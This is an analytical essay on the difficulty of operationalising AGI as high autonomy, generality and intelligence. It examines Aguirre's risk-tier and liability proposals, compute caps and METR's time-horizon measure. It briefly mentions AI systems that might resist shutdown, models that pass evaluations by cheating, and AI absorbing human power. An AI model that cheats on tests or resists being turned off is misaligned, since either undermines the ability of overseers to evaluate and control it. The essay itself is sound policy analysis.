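# Why it is hard to test for AGI defined as high autonomy, generality and intelligence together

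## The three-part definition and what a workable test requires

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to AI that can handle the broad range of mental work people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. The term caught on among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, they felt that colleagues had drifted into building single-purpose systems like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and they wanted a name for the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Most people now use the term loosely to mean a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence.

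Nobody has turned that loose meaning into an agreed definition. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. Neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

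The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to reserve their strictest rules for AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. Such rules need a test that a regulator, a judge or the two sides of a contract could each apply to a system and reach the same verdict. It is not clear that Aguirre's definition can supply one.

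### Why "human-level" is too vague

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives two reasons to drop "human-level AI", the common shorthand for AGI. First, people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach. Second, intelligence consists of many abilities that need not improve together in a machine, so even if someone set a human level for each ability, a machine would be well above it on some and well below it on others. The systems of early 2025, for example, were far better than people at rapid arithmetic but worse at abstract reasoning.

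Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population each give a different threshold. Conditions matter just as much, since a lawyer with a library and a free week is much harder to outperform than the same lawyer with neither.

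Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the same complaint mathematically. A generality score is a system's average performance on a collection of tasks, weighted by how often each comes up, within some budget of time, computing power and tools. Majumdar proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, and that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake. The second result is only a limited problem for regulators, who already approve cars and medicines on samples and tolerate some error. Because a generality score depends on the tasks, weights and budget, a claim of generality is incomplete without them.

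### Three properties at once

Aguirre's alternative definition, published in March 2025, requires high autonomy, generality and intelligence together. Autonomy is how far a system gets without a person directing or approving its steps. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can do, including tasks its developers never trained it for. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A system is AGI only if it reaches the threshold for "high" on all three, but the definition alone doesn't give numbers for those thresholds.

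Real machines can have one of these properties without the others. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A robot vacuum cleaner runs unattended for hours but can do only one thing. Aguirre insists on the combination because, so far, only people have it. It makes them effective, and a machine that had it could replace a whole person. A machine that lacks one of the properties still needs someone to supply what is missing.

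Aguirre's essay gives more than one answer to how high "high" is. If the combination of the three properties is currently unique to humans, the threshold is near human level. But Aguirre also defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and remarks that no human has this type of intelligence. These cannot both be the threshold. A table in the essay adds "weak" AGI, at about the average human level, and "partial" AGI, at expert level on most tasks but with limited autonomy. A company trying to find out whether a statute applies to its product needs a single threshold. Researchers also disagree about how finely to divide each property. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes both a two-way split between narrow and general systems and a competing scale with five levels of generality.

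The idea of combining these properties predates Aguirre's essay. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition names autonomy explicitly, requires breadth through "most economically valuable work", and sets a level of performance with "outperform humans". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note in *Unsocial Intelligence* that using paid work as the yardstick treats other kinds of work as less valuable.

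Aguilera Briones rates the charter wording "partial" on whether competent parties could agree on the outcome of a test. One could measure it in principle, but the measurement would be enormous and contested, and the wording doesn't specify what counts as an occupation, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or at what cost and speed. Aguilera Briones also rates it "partial" for autonomy because it doesn't state a position there. That seems harsh for a definition that opens with "highly autonomous", though OpenAI didn't say how autonomous that is. The wording was still on the company's site in mid-2026, after money had come to depend on the term AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Altman (2026) restated the mission in *Our principles* that April without defining AGI.

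### Agents, scaffolds and training compute

A system's autonomy depends on more than the model inside it. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that developers adjust during training until the network predicts text well. On its own, it only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or book a flight.

Developers turn a model into an agent, a system that takes actions itself, by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model's output includes a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and feeds everything back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop runs until the output marks the job as finished or somebody stops it. Some scaffolds also store notes between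 sessions, or have a second copy of the model check the first copy's work. Developers can therefore use the same weights in a passive chatbot and in an agent that works through the night.

Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and many-sided, depending on how self-directed and self-sufficient a system is and on where people deploy it. Autonomy also depends on competence. Aguirre calculates that if all 20 steps of a job must succeed, a system needs to be 97% reliable at each step to finish the job about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). A developer who set out only to make a model more accurate would therefore also make it more capable of working alone.

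Test results can depend heavily on the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the neutral scaffold of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with one that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' complaint that rival developers have no access to the second scaffold. Both scores measure the model and scaffold together, so a regulator would have to decide which scaffold counts.

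Training compute is far easier to measure. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. In early 2025, Aguirre estimated that training the GPT, Claude and Gemini models took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

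Training compute is an easily measured proxy for abilities that are hard to measure. More of it reliably improves scores on clearly defined measures, but by Aguirre's own account its link to broad abilities is looser. It also excludes whatever a scaffold adds and the extra computing that a model can use after training to work longer on a hard question. Counting it requires a convention, because a chip's speed can vary tenfold with the precision of the arithmetic. Aguirre suggests standardising on 16-bit operations.

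### Definitions that state a procedure

An operational definition states a procedure by which different people would reach the same verdict on the same system. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman published the idea in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that his experiments reached pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, which raised the question of what "pressure" meant where no instrument worked. His favourite example was length, which we can measure with a ruler across a room but must infer for the distance to the Moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Bridgman held that, strictly, two procedures define two concepts, and that the only justification for giving them one name is that they yield the same number wherever both work.

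Philosophers now regard the full doctrine, on which a concept is nothing more than its measurement, as extreme and outmoded, and nobody needs it to write a law. But Bridgman's condition for giving two measurements the same name is still useful. The two Astra scores don't meet it, because two procedures applied to the same model on the same benchmark gave results 37 points apart.

An operational definition must at least be possible to fail. As Aguilera Briones writes, "A definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed". A new name does not supply a criterion for failure. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI and asks a presidential adviser to propose a new one.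 The existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward human-set objectives, so for now the new name presumably applies even to a spam filter.

### What the law asks

Legal definitions must meet further requirements. Jonas Schuett, in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six from EU and US law and legislative practice.

| Requirement | What it asks | Where it comes from |
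|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that need no regulation, given the rule's purpose | Proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | Leave in every case that does need it | Effectiveness |
| Precise | Make it possible to determine clearly whether a case falls under the definition | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandable | Let people without expert knowledge apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
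| Practicable | Allow a decision with little effort, from information that is typically available | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice |

The requirements conflict. A limit on training compute would be precise and practicable, but it could become outdated if developers learn to get more out of less computing. "As capable as a human expert" would stay relevant but is far too imprecise. Practicability is also easy to underrate. Schuett's example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. No court could run one every time it had to decide whether a law applied.

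Schuett concludes that existing definitions of AI are too broad and too vague for lawmakers to use, and proposes that they name particular techniques, uses and capabilities instead. This is harder for AGI, because its decisive capability is the generality of its intelligence. Schuett doubts that any definition of that generality could meet the requirements, mainly because it would be highly vague. Schuett instead suggests regulating capabilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, defined as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. This definition is not clearly more precise, because read literally it covers any program that gets better with practice.

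One objection is that courts deal with imprecise words all the time. Schuett answers that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is among the vaguest terms, and that leaving the term to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how vague is too vague, and a good enough measure of generality would overturn it.

### All of the properties, or any of them

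Schuett recommends building a definition from several elements, and gives the example of a regulation that applies to facial recognition systems used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This is a joint definition, which means a system has to meet every condition. The rule therefore leaves out the face unlock on a phone, but it also leaves out a police face-recognition system built by another method, even though that system can also wrongly identify people. Under an either-or definition, a system has to meet at least one of the conditions. The rule would then cover the police system however it was built, but also the phone, the police payroll program and many spam filters.

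Aguirre's definition of AGI is joint, meaning a system must have high autonomy, generality and intelligence together. Suppose each property has its own test, and each test is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. A system that truly has all three properties would test high on all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a joint rule would miss more than a quarter of such systems. An either-or rule, which covers any system that tests high on at least one property, would miss only one in a thousand of them, but it would also wrongly cover 27% of the systems with none of the properties. Real errors would not be independent, and a developer who wants to stay outside a joint rule has to win the argument on only one property.

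Anyone who wants to turn Aguirre's definition into a rule therefore has to find out whether autonomy, generality and intelligence can each be measured well enough for opposing parties to accept the result, where to set the threshold on each scale, and which systems the rule would wrongly exclude.

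## Aguirre's proposal: risk tiers and exemptions from liability

Aguirre drafted two sets of rules based on the three-part definition. One is a licensing scheme that sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, mostly by how many of the three properties they have. The other would make developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm the systems cause, even if nobody was careless. The exact wording is in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay, contains a slightly different version of the tiers.

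Aguirre separates AI that governments should prohibit, mainly superintelligence (AI far beyond people in every domain), from AI they should manage. Definitions for a prohibition need to be "as crisp as possible", while those for management can have grey areas if strong institutions handle them. The three-part definition applies mostly to management, although Aguirre also opposes building full AGI until somebody can show how to control it.

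### The five tiers

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees such a limit, plus required features |
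| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The features required at RT-3 include strong cybersecurity, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and alignment with human values. Aguirre's essay describes alignment, getting a system to genuinely value what people want, as a far deeper challenge than training it to behave well.

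Aguirre would accept a safety case for RT-3 systems. The Future of Life Institute set an even stricter requirement, a mathematical proof that the system is controllable and will never resist being turned off. According to Aguirre, such proofs were possible in early 2025 only for quite short programs and simple properties, so the institute's requirement amounted to a ban.

Both versions impose duties before training, when there is no system to test. The developer would have to predict the finished model's properties, and Aguirre stresses how unreliable such predictions are. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text accurately, and it acquired many abilities they did not intend or foresee. A cautious developer could seek RT-3 approval for every large model, but a less cautious one could register a model as RT-2 and discover after training that it belonged in RT-3.

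Counting properties does make the scheme less sensitive to testing errors. If the test for each property is wrong one time in ten, as assumed earlier, a system that has all three would test high on at least two of them 97% of the time. It would therefore almost always face registration, a safety case and an audit.

### Strict liability and five ways out

Aguirre takes the ordinary American liability rule to be fault-based, so an injured person has to show that somebody did something wrong. Explosives, poisons and wild animals fall under strict liability, where the responsible party pays for the harm regardless of fault. Aguirre would extend strict liability to anyone who creates or operates a highly general, capable and autonomous system, by classing that activity as "abnormally dangerous". Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible for the system would be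 liable and would sort out the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a halt to work that clearly endangers the public.

A developer returns to ordinary liability if its system qualifies for any one of five safe harbours. The system may be "weak", performing roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks. It may be "narrow", with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that the developer specifically designed and trained it for. It may be "passive", with very little ability, even after modest modification, to act or carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement. It may have a safety guarantee, either a proof or a risk analysis that shows negligible expected harm. Finally, the developer may have kept computing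 power below a limit set at no more than a tenth of the RT-4 caps.

For the first four, the developer writes a safety case, which a government agency or an auditor credentialed by the agency must approve. For the last, credible estimates of the computing power are enough. A system with high generality and intelligence but low autonomy is therefore exempt from strict liability, whereas in the licensing scheme it only drops from RT-3 to RT-2. The liability rules apply the joint definition most directly, and an error about any single property has the most serious consequences there.

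### The criteria for "strong"

Appendix D defines a strong degree of each property and gives examples.

A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions relevant to the real world, without significant human oversight, or if it can easily be made to do so. Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots qualify, while GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.

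A model has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it wasn't deliberately trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 and the game-playing program MuZero meet this definition, but AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not.

A model has strong intelligence if it matches human experts on the tasks it does best. A general model has to match them across a broad range of tasks to qualify. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 and the voice assistant Siri don't.

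None of these criteria includes a number or a test. A regulator would have to decide how many steps are "many", how much oversight is "significant" and how wide a "broad range" is.

### Sorting six systems

The table below applies the criteria to five systems that Aguirre discusses and to GPT-6 Astra. "Listed" marks the verdicts from Aguirre's appendix.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
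|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No (listed) | Yes (listed) | RT-1 |
| Self-driving car | Yes (listed) | No (listed) | Depends how well it drives | RT-1 or RT-2 |
| GPT-4 | No (listed) | Yes (listed) | No (listed) | RT-1 |
| o3 | Unclear | Yes | Yes (listed) | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| MuZero | Unclear | Yes (listed) | Yes (listed) | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably RT-3 |

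AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is easy to classify. The Future of Life Institute also places it in RT-1, because it surpasses every human at one task and can do nothing else. But the same reasoning puts a neural network that reads handwritten postcodes in RT-1 once it reads them as well as a postal worker. Under the institute's rules, the network would need a safety audit by national authorities, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Under Aguirre's version, it might instead need a safety case "based on risk and use". That is more sensible, but it makes the requirements for RT-1 systems depend mostly on the regulator's view of the risk and very little on the three properties.

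Under these criteria, a self-driving car faces heavier rules when it becomes safer. A car that drives worse than an expert is strong only in autonomy, so it belongs in RT-1. Once it drives as well as an expert, it is also strong in intelligence and moves up to RT-2, which brings registration, a mandatory safety case and audits. Aguirre probably didn't intend this, since the main text describes self-driving cars as narrow, autonomous systems that need no enhanced liability beyond the regulation they already face. It happens because the criteria count competence as a source of danger, although in driving it mostly reduces danger.

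GPT-4's place in RT-1 depends on its lack of autonomy. Yet a scaffold can turn a language model into an agent. Aguirre cites AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, as one of the additions that can make AI systems more capable. If a free program could do that, somebody could "easily" make GPT-4 act by itself. Placing GPT-4 in RT-1 is still defensible if the autonomy criterion requires a system to be able to finish a many-step task, not merely attempt one. But then the criterion partly measures intelligence. Aguirre thinks language models had remained tool-like largely because they weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions.

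The tier for o3 depends on which version of the rules applies. The Future of Life Institute put it in RT-2 as a general and expert-level system, using an autonomy criterion that covers only what a system can already do. Aguirre's version also covers what somebody can easily make a system do, and o3 probably meets that criterion. *AGI is not a milestone* explains that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach o3 to search the web and use tools while reasoning. Aguirre also lists o3, with tools and a scaffold, as a possible "partial AGI" with "significant but limited" autonomy. The appendix doesn't specify whether that counts as strong autonomy.

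MuZero, the oddest of the six, is a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules. Its listed strengths put it at least in RT-2, above GPT-4 and level with o3, although a program that plays board games poses little danger. Whether MuZero is general depends on whether the "system" is the learning method or the trained network. The same method learned all the games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and the network that plays Go can't play chess. Aguirre elsewhere describes AlphaGo, the company's earlier Go program, as capable but narrow.

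MuZero also poses a problem for the definition of autonomy. A game of Go can take a couple of hundred moves, and no human approves any of them. Read literally, the institute's criterion covers any many-step task, so MuZero is strong in all three properties and its developer would have to prove mathematically that it won't resist shutdown. Aguirre's version includes the phrase "real-world relevant", which presumably excludes board games, though grammatically the phrase may modify only "complex actions" and not "many-step tasks".

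GPT-6 Astra fits the description of RT-3 far better. The AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge elite mathematicians, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It also lists a score of 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. In early 2025, Aguirre doubted that any single person could reach even 35% on that exam. On the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that it can learn new tasks.

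OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that Astra's scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam fall short of expert level across a broad range of tasks. To judge that argument, a regulator would also need to know how human experts score on the same tests. OpenAI says it worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with an internal model more capable than Astra. Aguirre's tiers would require approval before OpenAI trained such a model, but they don't specify whether using it inside the company, without ever selling it, counts as deployment.

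### Two thresholds for AGI

Aguirre's essay gives two very different thresholds for AGI. The opening summary describes full AGI as combining the three properties at levels "matching or exceeding top human capability". The appendix classes a system as AGI if it can do many-step tasks without much oversight, has a wide scope and matches human experts across a broad range of tasks. An agent that handles long software projects and does expert work in mathematics, law and chemistry meets the appendix's threshold, but it fails the summary's if it can't also run a company or manage a research programme as well as the best people do.

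Most of the industry falls between the two thresholds. The developers of the leading agents of 2026 would have needed government approval before they began training under the lower threshold, but probably none of them would have under the higher one. The higher threshold appears at the front of the essay and the lower one at the back, so a company and a regulator could each quote the essay to support opposite conclusions.

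RT-3 systems are eligible for a licence, although the appendix calls them AGI without qualification and the essay's campaign site, Keep the Future Human, states that nobody should build systems with high levels of all three properties until their security is guaranteed. RT-3 could be a safety margin below full AGI. Rules often apply some way before the point of real danger, and Aguirre asks for "enormous care" with systems that approach the threshold of full AGI. But the appendix's unqualified use of "AGI" counts against this reading.

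Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute also define Tool AI differently. Aguirre uses the term for AI that lacks at least one of the three properties, whereas the institute includes any AI that people can control with a degree of assurance suited to its risk tier. A system with all three properties and a valid proof of controllability would therefore be a tool under the institute's definition but an AGI under Aguirre's.

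A more practical inconsistency is that the safe harbour for "weak" systems depends on the tasks a developer intends the system for, while the criterion for "strong" intelligence depends on the tasks the system does best. An agent sold for settling insurance disputes might handle them less well than an experienced adjuster, even though its underlying model matches experts in programming, mathematics and chemistry. The agent would be weak under the liability rules and strong under the licensing rules. Since developers choose the intended use, they have some control over their own liability. Judging both weak and strong intelligence on the system's best tasks would close this loophole.

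The safe harbour for narrow systems may exclude designs that Aguirre recommends. One is a model with half its training budget spent on general learning and half on a small range of tasks, so that its superhuman skill in those tasks rests on near-human general intelligence. Such a model doesn't have the "fixed and quite limited" scope that the safe harbour requires. If it could also act by itself, its developer would have to rely on limited computing power or a guarantee of safety instead.

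### Properties that rise together

Aguirre concedes that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI than for superintelligence, where a limit on computing power can largely serve as the line. General AI already exists, and no current definition of AGI would get everyone to agree on whether or when AGI exists. The essay's categories are points along continuous scales.

Aguirre makes a more damaging concession in a footnote, which says that pushing a system very hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the other two. In the 20-step job, for example, greater accuracy also means greater autonomy. Autonomy also brings some generality, even in a seemingly narrow task like driving, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the world before it is reliable enough to drive unsupervised.

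The safe harbours depend on developers being able to limit one property while improving the others. The most valuable case is the passive "oracle", a smart and general system that only answers questions. Aguirre wants companies to build such systems but admits that it may be hard to make one that nobody could easily turn into an agent. If adding a scaffold is enough to do that, a general and intelligent system is almost never passive in the required sense, and testing for all three properties amounts to testing only for generality and intelligence.

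Aguirre suggests that developers could train "myopic" models with a limited ability to plan, or build oracles that avoid answering questions about actions. The first remedy is more convincing as a legal category because it limits what the model can do. The second may only train the model to decline certain questions, and Aguirre advises regulators to assume that users will remove any guardrail they can from widely available models. Neither remedy comes with a test of whether it has worked.

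Aguirre's later paper *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, uses the same three properties. It warns that AI will absorb human power as it becomes more "intelligent, general, and especially autonomous". Autonomy, the property it emphasizes, is the one that a scaffold can add after training.

### Who has to prove what

The best reply to these difficulties is that a regulator doesn't have to resolve them alone. Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer who wants a safe harbour must make the case for it, and an unclear case can fail. This largely removes the advantage developers otherwise have under a joint definition. It also gives the work to the developer, who knows far more about its model than any agency does.

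The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear, but an auditor still needs to know what must be proved. Two honest auditors could read the same safety case and disagree about whether a day of programming is "modest" modification. The draft also leaves unclear who must prove what first. Strict liability applies to systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, so a court might well require the injured person to prove those three things before the developer has to claim any safe harbour. Aguirre's rationale suggests the opposite order, with the developer showing that a powerful model isn't abnormally dangerous. The draft leaves it to later standards to settle how courts should treat a developer who never claimed a safe harbour.

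Aguirre also relies on those standards to define the terms. Company consortia, working with non-profit groups and government agencies, would write them and work out how regulators should grant safe harbours. This is a normal way to make technical rules, but it means that the definition isn't yet a test and that the companies with the most to lose would help to write it. Aguirre also wants the liability law to come before the detailed standards, so judges in the earliest cases would probably have only the appendix's adjectives to guide them.

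*AGI is not a milestone*, a general critique of the concept, goes further and argues that no level of capability has particular significance, because a system's effects depend heavily on the setting in which people use it. It also argues that only hindsight can show whether a system was transformative. This conflicts with Aguirre's claim that the capability levels correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society. The conflict is less of a problem for the law, because a legal limit can work even if nothing special happens at that exact point. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour does, but only because everyone can measure speed.

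### The compute caps behind the definition

Computing power is the only thing in the proposal that people can measure in this way, and Aguirre uses it as a backstop. RT-4 prohibits any model that uses more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, which no developer had done by March 2025, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation. Aguirre roughly estimates that o3 would have had to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve the original ARC-AGI puzzles as fast as a person. The appendix applies RT-4 to any model that "also" exceeds a cap, which could mean only models that already have all three properties, but the main text applies the caps to every model.

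A model's total includes every computation that could have affected it, such as data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training counts too, so developers can't get under the cap this way. The rules still leave some room for judgement, because the count stops wherever a human has made a "significant" change to the input and leaves out trial models that a human decided to discard.

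Aguirre acknowledges that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that a cap is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. The cap is mainly a backstop against superintelligence. The proposal also uses compute to set a safe harbour from stricter liability, which works against the definition because it applies whatever properties the system has. Its limits can be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP in training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in operation. A model with high autonomy, generality and intelligence that stayed under both limits would still be in RT-3, but its developer would face only ordinary liability. Frontier models can now stay under the training limit.

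Better algorithms make that outcome more likely every year. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would take 10²⁶ about two and a half years later, moving it from the prohibition line to the edge of the safe harbour. Aguirre's plan allows an international agency to lower the cap in response, but the agency would then need another way to tell how capable the smaller models had become.

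## Measuring autonomy: task length, human oversight and actual use

Aguirre's draft rules count a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight. A regulator who wanted to measure this would probably turn first to the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on roughly half the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

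Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that researchers have no standard way to measure how autonomous an agent is, so there is no official alternative to METR's measure.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts by timing people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks, according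 to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on every task without human help. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check any run that seems to have passed by cheating. The whole evaluation takes at least a week or two, which a regulator could manage.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which one can write as

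p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success drops as tasks lengthen. The time horizon is h, because at t = h the formula gives exactly one half.

The 50% success rate used to define a model's time horizon is an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only the horizon can't tell which of these groups a given task belongs to.

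### The latest horizons

The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that their horizons had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, whereas METR had found a doubling every six or seven months since 2019.

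METR has had trouble making its tests long enough. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 that January, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable, because the set had too few tasks that long. The November report added longer tasks, but its full title still ends by describing capabilities that "are getting harder to measure". On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, which makes human working time an awkward unit for measuring what models can do.

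The margins of error are wide. One of the measure's main authors, listing its limitations for METR (2026), gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, a difference equal to about a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Opus 4.5's true horizon could therefore have been well above or well below a legal threshold of, say, eight hours. The larger set of tasks narrowed the range, but METR still has no precise figure for any one model. The author is much more confident about the trend across models than about the horizon of a particular model.

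### The choice of success rate

The 50% success rate is a convention, and METR also publishes time horizons at 80%. tdo (2025) notes in *tdko's Shortform*, citing METR's report, that GPT-5's horizon drops from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% to 25 minutes at 80%. A law that covered models with horizons above one hour would therefore apply to GPT-5 only if it used the 50% rate.

Those two points determine the rest of GPT-5's curve (k is about 0.8). Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and at that rate the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of roughly 70 seconds. This figure is only illustrative because METR's data can't support estimates so far from the middle of the curve. Its author estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks in every band of length, almost none of them faulty, to measure a 99% horizon.

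The 80% horizon can get *shorter* when a model improves at very long tasks, because the curve used to estimate it has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the results for short and long tasks separately. This would matter in court, since a developer could improve its model and drop below the legal threshold.

The success rate a regulator should choose depends on the rule's purpose. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its accounts unsupervised cares about high reliability. A regulator worried about an agent breaking into computer systems might care about a 10% success rate, since a failed attempt may have few consequences for the agent and it can try again.

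### Skill and independence in one number

METR says the time horizon measures how hard a task is, based on how long it takes people, and not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's time horizon can also differ widely from the time it can work alone. By late 2025, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was reporting that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a workplace chat application. METR's central estimate of the time horizon for Opus 4.5, released that November, was under five hours.

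A horizon can also grow when supervision has not changed. If a developer makes a model better at finding bugs, it will complete longer tasks in METR's tests and its horizon will rise. Under Aguirre's definition, the same improvement would count as both intelligence and autonomy. The tests also leave out ordinary feedback. An agent that stops halfway through a job to ask which of two designs the customer prefers might be doing the right thing in an office, but in METR's tests there is nobody to answer. METR acknowledges that a three-year horizon would be ambiguous for this reason. It could mean that an AI can replace a worker who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or one who gets none, and METR has no tasks with back-and-forth between model and person that would settle which.

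METR removes the human and sees what the model can finish. This is still a fair test of the appendix's criterion for strong autonomy as Aguirre wrote it, because that criterion is itself partly about competence. But the result doesn't measure autonomy separately from intelligence, as a definition with three properties requires.

The tasks are also mostly about software. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The METR author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that even the software tasks are unrealistic, and quotes the original paper's list of differences from real work: software can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few involve scarce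 resources. METR has since added more open-ended work. In one exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

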